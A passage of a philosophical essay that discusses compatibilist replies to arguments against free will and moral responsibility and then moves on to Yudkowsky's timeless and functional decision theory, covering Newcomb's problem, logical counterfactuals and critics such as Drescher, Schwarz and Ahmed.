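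*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, a January 2026 LessWrong essay, argues for a similar position against the author and podcaster Sam Harris, who denies free will. It distinguishes "Could₁", meaning a person would have acted differently if their reasons or circumstances had been different, from "Could₂", meaning they might have acted differently even if the universe were rewound to exactly the same state. The essay argues that people ordinarily mean Could₁. For example, "The car could have gone faster" means that it would have done so if the driver had pressed harder on the accelerator.

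This shows that "could" has such a use, but nobody thinks cars have free will. A libertarian can agree about cars and still believe that people mean something stronger when they say the judge could have shown mercy. Danielle also satisfies Could₁, since she might well have chosen the blond puppy if she didn't have her condition.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

Van Inwagen anticipated the conditional analysis. He suggests going through his argument and replacing each "could have" with "would have, if he had chosen to". If the premises are still true, the argument still works. If a premise becomes false, he will conclude that the replacement changed its meaning, because he has given separate reasons for believing each of the original premises. A compatibilist therefore has to find something wrong with those reasons.

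The American philosopher David Lewis tried to do this in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He argued that "could have made L false" has two meanings. In the strong sense, the judge could have done something that would itself have broken a law of nature or caused an event that broke one. In the weak sense, he could have done something and, if he had, some law would have been broken, though not necessarily by his act or anything it caused.

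If the judge had raised his hand, then on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals the distant past would have been the same, but a tiny event contrary to our laws, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, would have occurred shortly before he moved. Raising his hand would not have caused this event, because the event would have come first. The judge could therefore have made L false in the weak sense, which makes line 6 of the argument wrong in that sense. In the strong sense, line 6 is right but line 5 is wrong, because raising his hand would have been incompatible with P₀ and L together without itself breaking any law. Van Inwagen's example of the physicist supports line 6 only in the strong sense, because the accelerator would cause the protons to break the law.

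Van Inwagen answered that acting freely in a deterministic world would still take an ability to perform miracles. Beebee rejects this in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, but thinks Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people have such an ability. Her remedy is "a broadly conditional account of abilities". Lewis left the outline of a different account when he died in 2001. As Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat*, he proposed that people are able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. Danielle's condition looks like such an obstacle, but a mild preference for black dogs does not.

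Much like Lewis's small miracle, setting a variable by hand on one of Yudkowsky's causal graphs leaves the past alone and suspends the rule that led from the past to the decision. But Lewis concludes that the judge was able to raise his hand, and so rejects line 7. Yudkowsky would accept line 7 if "could" refers to physical possibility, but would deny that choosing requires physically possible alternatives.

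A libertarian will say that this concedes the main point. But Yudkowsky has explained why people would feel able to do otherwise even if only one choice were ever physically possible. If he is right, the feeling is not good evidence for the stronger kind of alternatives that libertarians want.

### The ultimate source of a decision

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything. When people act for reasons, they act as they do because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the relevant mental respects. They would need to have chosen to be that way on the basis of earlier values and preferences, but they would have to be responsible for those too, and so on without end. The argument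 does not assume determinism, because a person would not have created a character trait that arose by chance either.

Yudkowsky discusses a person who runs into a burning orphanage but would have stayed outside if their parents hadn't taught them to help others. He denies that the parents therefore made the decision, because an event can have any number of causes. For example, every asteroid large enough to reach the ground could have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy by hitting Lee Harvey Oswald at the right moment. The person's upbringing and their own decision can both have caused them to run in.

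He also points out that the rescuer's present self screens off their upbringing. If a different childhood had produced exactly the same brain, that brain would have made the same decision. No one in the rescuer's past deliberated about this fire, either. Superhero comics may have helped make the rescuer brave, but their writers never weighed the danger of this building against the lives of these children.

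Yudkowsky suggests that people believe there must be some further chooser because they examine their motives one at a time and find that none is decisive. Concern for the children, for instance, would have given way if the rescuer had needed to enter the building next door to prevent a nuclear war. But the motives and the way they combine can together settle the choice, even though no motive could settle it alone, so nothing beyond them is needed to decide which one wins.

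Strawson could accept all of this, because he claims only that the rescuer did not create the self that decided, not that parents or comics decide in the rescuer's place. Screening off does not answer him either, because it concerns what someone will do, and responsibility may also depend on how they became who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* mentions dollar bills, which are genuine only if the government authorised their production. A perfect counterfeit would work in any vending machine, since its present state screens off its origin from its effects, but it would still be a counterfeit.

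Yudkowsky agrees with Strawson that complete self-creation is impossible. He compares it to an author's control over a character's personality, past and decisions. Even this much control over oneself would not be enough, because something would have influenced the author's choices. What Yudkowsky calls "Author*" control would require people to write their whole lives without those lives having influenced them beforehand. He imagines a woman, Jane, who travels back in time, builds herself from atoms and supervises her own childhood. She still lacks Author* control, because the life she is arranging has already shaped her preferences. One could also ask why this time loop exists rather than another, and the answer would presumably lie in the laws of physics.

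Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible, while Yudkowsky concludes that the feeling of choosing freely could not have meant that people created themselves. He prefers to interpret it as a sign that people believe they can carry out any of several actions without interference, do not yet know which they will take, and are judging the consequences by their own emotions and morals.

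Yudkowsky had half remembered the idea of Author* control from a paper he could not find. Kip Werking replied under the post that it was probably his own draft about the evolution of biases that favour belief in free will, which distinguished "actual control" from "novelist control", and Yudkowsky agreed. Werking objected that nobody had doubted that people have local control. He wrote that people were disturbed because circumstances outside their control had fixed their lives before they were born. In his example, a person whom an alien created five seconds ago with a desire to pick up an apple would have local control over picking it up, but the thought would terrify most people.

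Yudkowsky answered that the alien is part of what frightens people, because a much more powerful player may have further plans for them. He also objected that talk of a life written "before" birth mixes the view from inside time with the view from outside it. Werking pointed out that he had said "fixed", not "written", and that nobody worries that a comment will get typed even if its author stops typing. Werking is right that refuting this sort of fatalism does not meet the demand for an ultimate source.

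*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* accepts part of that demand. It says that people are the "proximate" authors of their actions, because they come from their own deliberation, and that this is enough to hold people accountable for the sake of deterrence, rehabilitation and public safety. But it also says that nobody deserves to suffer as retribution, because that would require ultimate authorship. Yudkowsky did not settle this question in his exchange with Werking, where he said that moral responsibility belonged to "a whole different class of arguments".

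### Responsibility and manipulation

In "Causality and Moral Responsibility", Yudkowsky imagines two slightly different versions of a man called John outside a burning orphanage. Both are afraid and know how guilty they would feel if they ran. John-1 runs away, while John-2 goes in and rescues a toddler. Yudkowsky considers John-1 cowardly and John-2 heroic, even if physics determined what each would do. Their decisions came from their own fear and sense of duty, and learning that they were deterministic would not have told them what to do.

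The comparison with a Lego adding machine supports the claim that John-1 really decided, but it doesn't show that he deserves blame, since nobody blames a calculator for a wrong sum.

Yudkowsky then supposes that an alien built Lenin, knowing that Lenin would enslave millions. He thinks Lenin would be just as much of a "jerk" as if he had grown up normally, though the alien would be a bigger one. He reasons that nothing should affect a person's responsibility unless it plays a role in that person's brain. So it should make no difference whether natural selection produced someone or an alien assembled them five minutes ago, provided the results are physically identical.

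Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who denies that people have the free will that responsibility requires, uses manipulation to argue for the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his four cases, in each of which a man commits murder while meeting the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility:

| Case | What leads to the murder |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulators control his decisions from moment to moment by stimulating his brain |
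| 2 | Manipulators program his psychology in advance, and he then lives an apparently normal life |
| 3 | Strong indoctrination shapes him throughout childhood |
| 4 | He develops normally in a deterministic universe |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that the man in Case 1 is not responsible. He finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that the man in Case 4 is not responsible either. He argues that the best explanation for why the man is not responsible in any of the four cases is that factors beyond his control determined the murder.

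A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that even compatibilists usually distinguish manipulation from ordinary determinism, and that Yudkowsky had conflated the two. Many compatibilists look for a relevant difference between Cases 1 and 4. Others, including Harry Frankfurt, accept that a manipulated person can be responsible. Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it. He thought it irrelevant whether natural forces or another person's designs had produced the character. Yudkowsky's verdict on Lenin is close to Frankfurt's view.

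He makes one exception, for an alien mechanism that seizes and overrides Lenin's decisions. This probably excuses the man in Case 1 but not the man in Case 2, so Yudkowsky can reject Pereboom's argument at its first step. Pereboom later changed Case 1 to make this harder. In the newer version, neuroscientists press a button just before the man starts to reason, which makes his reasoning more selfish but leaves him to reach the decision himself. Nothing overrides the decision, so it seems Yudkowsky must hold the man responsible, unless he thinks pressing the button creates a different person.

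In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible when they act from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and has become their own through a suitable history. A person acting from the mechanism must be able to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and in at least some situation must act differently because there is a good reason to. Danielle's aversion would probably fail this test. People make the mechanism their own, usually as they grow up, by coming to see themselves, on appropriate evidence, as the source of their behaviour and as fair targets for praise and blame.

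An adult assembled by an alien five minutes ago has not been through any such process, even if he seems to remember it. Fischer and Ravizza would therefore say he is not yet responsible, while Yudkowsky would treat him exactly like his physical duplicate. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement helps less with Case 2, because someone programmed from birth could still grow up and come to see himself as responsible.

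A person's history affects how other people judge them. The philosopher Gary Watson discussed Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys and whose life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and imprisonment. Watson observed that learning about this past makes people ambivalent about blaming Harris, though he did not argue that it had left Harris incapable of responsible action. Yudkowsky could say that the past matters as evidence about what was going on in Harris's mind, or that it arouses pity without reducing blame.

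Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo studied such judgements in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017). Their first experiment confirmed earlier findings that people hold someone less responsible for an outcome if another person manipulated them into causing it. In six further experiments, they varied the manipulation to find out which features produced this effect. Judgements of responsibility fell most when the manipulation "bypassed" the person's own mental states, so that the outcome depended less on what that person thought or wanted.

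This gives compatibilists a reply to Pereboom. If people excuse the man in Case 1 because they think his own reasoning made little difference, their judgement does not carry over to Case 4, where the murder depends on his reasoning in the ordinary way. It also fits Yudkowsky's claim that being manipulated by an alien is unlike being determined by physics, since an alien who wanted a particular result could adjust its methods until it got that result, and physics has no such aim. But the participants tended to excuse manipulated people, which counts against his view of Lenin to the extent that such judgements are evidence.

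Experiments like these can show which features of a story lead people to excuse someone, but not whether people are right to do so. They matter to Pereboom's argument because it relies on readers' judgements about his first case. They matter less to Strawson's, since he tries to show that ultimate responsibility is impossible by working out what it would require.

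## From physical control to decisions as logical facts

Yudkowsky worked out his argument that nobody can change a moment of time while he was developing a decision theory. He outlined that theory on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and described it there as the hidden background to his 2008 posts on free will. In those posts, he argued that people control the future by causing it. The theory adds that they should also choose as if they controlled the answer to a mathematical problem, wherever in the universe something computes it.

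### From "thou art physics" to "thou art math"

For Yudkowsky, a computation is an abstract procedure that many physical things can carry out, as two calculators can both multiply 123 by 456. His one-sentence version of the theory begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and extends this to every other instance or simulation of that computation. So if an accurate simulation of you faces the same problem, you should choose as though you were deciding for it too.

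In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky applied this to determinism. He described a function that computes, from the complete state of the universe a billion years ago, whether you will raise your hand today. Its value is fixed, but someone could know the whole ancient state without knowing that value, and the value is "yes" if and only if you decide to raise your hand. Yudkowsky called determining such a value "logical control". He summed up the idea as "Thou art math" and considered it "essentially the same idea as timeless control and thou art physics".

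He also thought that adding the explicit theory to the earlier posts "kills off entirely the question of 'free will'". In his example, upbringing determines which person makes a decision, but the decision is still up to that person. In the theory's terms, we hold the starting state of the computation fixed and vary only its output. This does not meet Strawson's demand for an ultimate source.

Yudkowsky credited only one other person, the computer scientist Gary Drescher, with seeing that a fixed function can be controlled from inside. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher compares choosing to the spinning of a motor. Both are mechanical processes that really take place, even if their outcomes are predetermined. He also argues that it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act does not cause, even something in the past. He calls the connection between the act and its goal a subjunctive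 means-end relation.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* shortly before Yudkowsky's outline. He imagines being a decision algorithm with source code S and asks what follows if S returns Y instead of Z. Every program that runs S on the same input will receive Y, and every program logically equivalent to S will also return Y. The physical universe can be regarded as a program that contains S, so choosing an output is also a choice about how the universe runs.

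Wei Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory because its algorithm keeps considering possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it pays you $10,000 if you would have paid on heads. The algorithm pays even after the coin lands heads, because a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average.

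### A program that contains its own chooser

Newcomb's problem is the standard test for theories of this kind. An open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev wrote the problem as a short program. In simplified form:

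```
world():
    closed = 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return closed + extra
```

Here agent() returns 1 for taking the closed box and 2 for taking both. In the first line, the predictor runs the agent's program to fill the box, and the second line is the agent's actual choice.

Neither program receives any input or uses chance, so each has only one possible output. If agent() returns 1, then world() returning $1,000,000 is a mathematical fact, just like 123 × 456 being 56,088. But running world() requires running agent(), and the result is $1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 and $1,000 if it returns 2. Vladimir Nesov adds in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that an agent usually cannot infer beforehand that "agent() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1.

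A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it would cause. By the time of the second line, the closed box is full or empty and the choice can't affect it:

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, so the causal decision theorist takes both. The predictor's copy did the same, so the predictor left the closed box empty. Causal decision theorists know that they leave with less money than people who take only the closed box, but they answer that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, and that nothing anyone does in front of the boxes can change what is in them.

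Yudkowsky's view of copies changed between 2008 and 2009. In *Timeless Control*, he wrote that computing the future in advance just creates another copy of it and does not affect the causal relations inside the universe. You therefore still make your own decision even if a predictor has simulated you. In the 2009 theory, you also determine what the simulation does. This is compatible with the earlier claim but much stronger, because it means you determine the simulation's output without causing it.

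One commenter preferred to say that people "choose" the output, because "control" suggests causation. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether logical causality might be only a convenient way to organise uncertainty and a winning way to define counterfactuals. He admitted there might be "some justice" in this.

### What connects one mathematical fact to another

The person holding the glass controls the spill because a causal arrow runs from the drop to the spill. Yudkowsky argues that some arrows must also start from mathematical facts. Suppose two calculators are set to multiply 123 by 456, and an inspector examines both completely before one goes to Mars and the other to Venus. She knows everything about their shared past, so by the usual rules of causal graphs, learning what one displays should not change what she expects the other to display. But if she hasn't done the multiplication herself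 and hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will rightly expect the same number on Venus. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another common ancestor, representing the result of the abstract calculation.

This is a good argument about how to represent ignorance, but it doesn't show that the product of two numbers causes anything. Anyone who has done the multiplication can leave the extra variable out, whereas the factory remains a cause of both calculators no matter how much anyone knows about it.

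The arrows also have to limit what an agent may infer when it supposes a choice. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher imagines an agent choosing among actions worth 1 to 7. It knows that the last action is worth 7 and that it always picks the best. If it supposes that it picks the action worth 6, it can infer that this action is worth at least 7, contradicting its actual value. Yudkowsky avoids this by cutting the output off from the reasons that produced it, just as setting D to 0 cut the drop off from the bumped elbow. The agent then works out only what lies downstream of the output.

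In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher objected that it was unclear what lies downstream of a decision. Yudkowsky had told him, roughly, that computation A depends on computation B if supposing an output for B lets us infer the output of A. Drescher's counterexample is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor works out whether you would take only the large box if you saw $1,000,000 in it, and whether some very distant digit of pi is zero. It puts the money in if exactly one answer is yes.

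You see the money. Taking one box implies that the digit is not zero, and taking both implies that it is zero. By Yudkowsky's test you control the digit, so you should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. But people who take both boxes find the money only when the digit is zero, about one time in ten, while those who take one box find it about nine times in ten.

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. He preferred to fix it by treating the money in the box as a physical effect of both the decision and the digit, so that supposing a different decision would change the contents of the box but not the digit of pi. Drescher doubted that the theory could separate mathematical reasoning from physical observation in this way. Someone who reads the output of an automatic theorem prover, for example, seems to be doing both.

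One could say instead that people control only computations that contain their own. Running world() involves running agent(), but computing a digit of pi does not. This rule excludes Drescher's digit, but it also excludes a case that Nesov and Wei Dai want to include, where the predictor uses a program that always gives the same answer as agent() but works in a completely different way.

### Supposing a false output

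If agent() returns 1, asking what would follow if it returned 2 means supposing a mathematical falsehood. The counterfactual about the glass, by contrast, broke the rules of its graph but involved no contradiction. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the general problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Someone playing a video game can try things and see what the game does, but an agent inside the universe is "the universe poking itself", and it is hard to define what choosing means for it.

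Slepnev's agent deals with this by searching for proofs of statements such as "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" and taking the action with the highest proved payoff. This can go wrong because in ordinary logic "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false. A commenter on his post described a world where the payoff is 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose the agent accepts that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 5. It then returns 2 and receives 5. Both statements are true, but the first is true only because the agent never returned 1.

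The commenter had in mind an agent that relies on probable statements, but an agent that requires proof can make the same mistake. Let C be the conjunction of those two statements. Suppose the agent acts on the first such comparison it proves, and looks for a proof of C first. If it finds one, it returns 2, which makes C true. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about C can also prove C. The agent then finds the proof and takes the worse option.

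Slepnev's own agent avoids this problem because it keeps searching and can work out each action's true payoff from the code of world(). If it also proved a false payoff for returning 1, the two results would contradict each other. From the contradiction it could prove that returning 1 has any payoff whatsoever, so it would return 1, and its proof system would have proved a falsehood. Another safeguard is a rule that the agent must take any action it proves it will not take. These safeguards lead to good decisions in simple worlds, but they don't explain what it means to say that world() *would* have returned something else.

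In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this a central objection to functional decision theory, the later version that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Schwarz had reviewed their paper for a journal. An agent following the theory asks what would happen if the theory's decision function gave one answer or another. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function had recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Even if we could block such inferences, we would still need to know whether the function's answers to other problems stay the same.

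Schwarz also asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible. "I am the kind of agent who takes one box" could have been true even if it is false, and a reliable predictor would respond to whether the agent is of that kind. His objection leaves open whether someone could find a workable theory of logical counterfactuals, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as the main open question.

### Accepting physical control without logical control

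A reader can agree with every 2008 post about control and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor acted before the choice. The causal decision theorist changes the act and holds everything upstream of it fixed, as we did with the glass. Yudkowsky's later theory instead changes the output of the abstract computation, which is upstream of both the act and the prediction. The fact that we are part of physics doesn't determine which of these to change.

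His reasons for the cuts also differ. In "Timeless Control" he uses the graph "that the statistics force you to draw", whereas in "Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory" he lets people define counterfactuals in whatever way produces a winning theory.

However, winning is hard to measure. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who predicts people's reactions very well, and a victim who could avoid ruin by paying one dollar. Functional decision theorists refuse to pay, since people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Those who pay do better among people already facing the blackmailer, but those who would refuse may do better among all people, because they are blackmailed less often. Whether functional decision theory wins depends on which comparison matters, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

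### A bet on the past

Newcomb's problem needs an extraordinary predictor, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed found a case that needs only determinism. In "Betting on the Past" (2014), you must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

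If determinism is true, taking Bet 1 means that P is false and you lose $1, while taking Bet 2 means that P is true and you win $1. Evidential decision theorists, who choose the act that would be the best news, take Bet 2. Causal decision theorists reason that they can't affect the past and that Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true, so they take Bet 1 and are certain to lose $1.

The 2008 method gives the causal answer, since it holds the past fixed. Logical control favours Bet 2, because whether the ancient state of the world leads to your taking Bet 2 is the same sort of question as whether it leads to your raising your hand.

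Melissa Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends causal decision theory against a related dilemma posed by Adam Elga. Fusco treats the laws of nature as predictors and relies on "decision dependence", which means that an option can look better or worse as people become surer that they will take it. This does not by itself change the verdict in Ahmed's case, where the gap between the bets stays at $9 however confident someone is of P. A causal decision theorist could instead ignore any outcome that the unaffected facts make impossible, such as taking Bet 1 when P is true. Bet 1 then loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1, so Bet 2 is better without any appeal to logical control.

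The blog post *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* argues that determinism directly supports functional decision theory. If a deterministic agent had chosen differently, the past must have been different too, back to when the predictor scanned the agent, so the boxes would have had different contents. But Yudkowsky's theory holds the starting state fixed and supposes a different output. Reasoning back to a different past also leads to bad advice that Yudkowsky meant his theory to avoid. If smoking were harmless but a gene caused both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, a different choice about smoking might imply a different gene. People would then give up cigarettes to avoid a cancer that cigarettes don't cause.

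### Who does the controlling

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that people can, in a sense, control things they do not cause, including things in the past. He imagines a deterministic AI and a perfect copy of it, far apart in identical rooms with identical whiteboards. Whatever the AI decides to write on its whiteboard also appears on the other. The AI can't cause the words to appear there, but it would be odd for it to treat them as outside its control.

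Soares, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, does not think that he personally can control the past. The predictor simulated only his procedure for deciding a simple problem, not the whole person with all his memories. He says that this procedure controls the future that follows each of its instances. The closed box is full because the procedure takes one box. Control still runs forward in time, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, but it now belongs to the procedure rather than to the person standing in front of the boxes. A causal decision theorist can accept that description and still ask why the person should choose on the procedure's behalf.

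Drescher raised a similar worry about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If he played it against Yudkowsky, the reasoning they shared would be too abstract to be either of them. Nothing in that reasoning would favour Drescher's winnings over Yudkowsky's, although Drescher himself would prefer his own. He therefore preferred to think of himself as a particular physical person and to reason that if he cooperates, Yudkowsky will too. This removes the need to believe "thou art math", but it still relies on an "if" that is not causal, and a general theory would need to include an account of when such an "if" is true.
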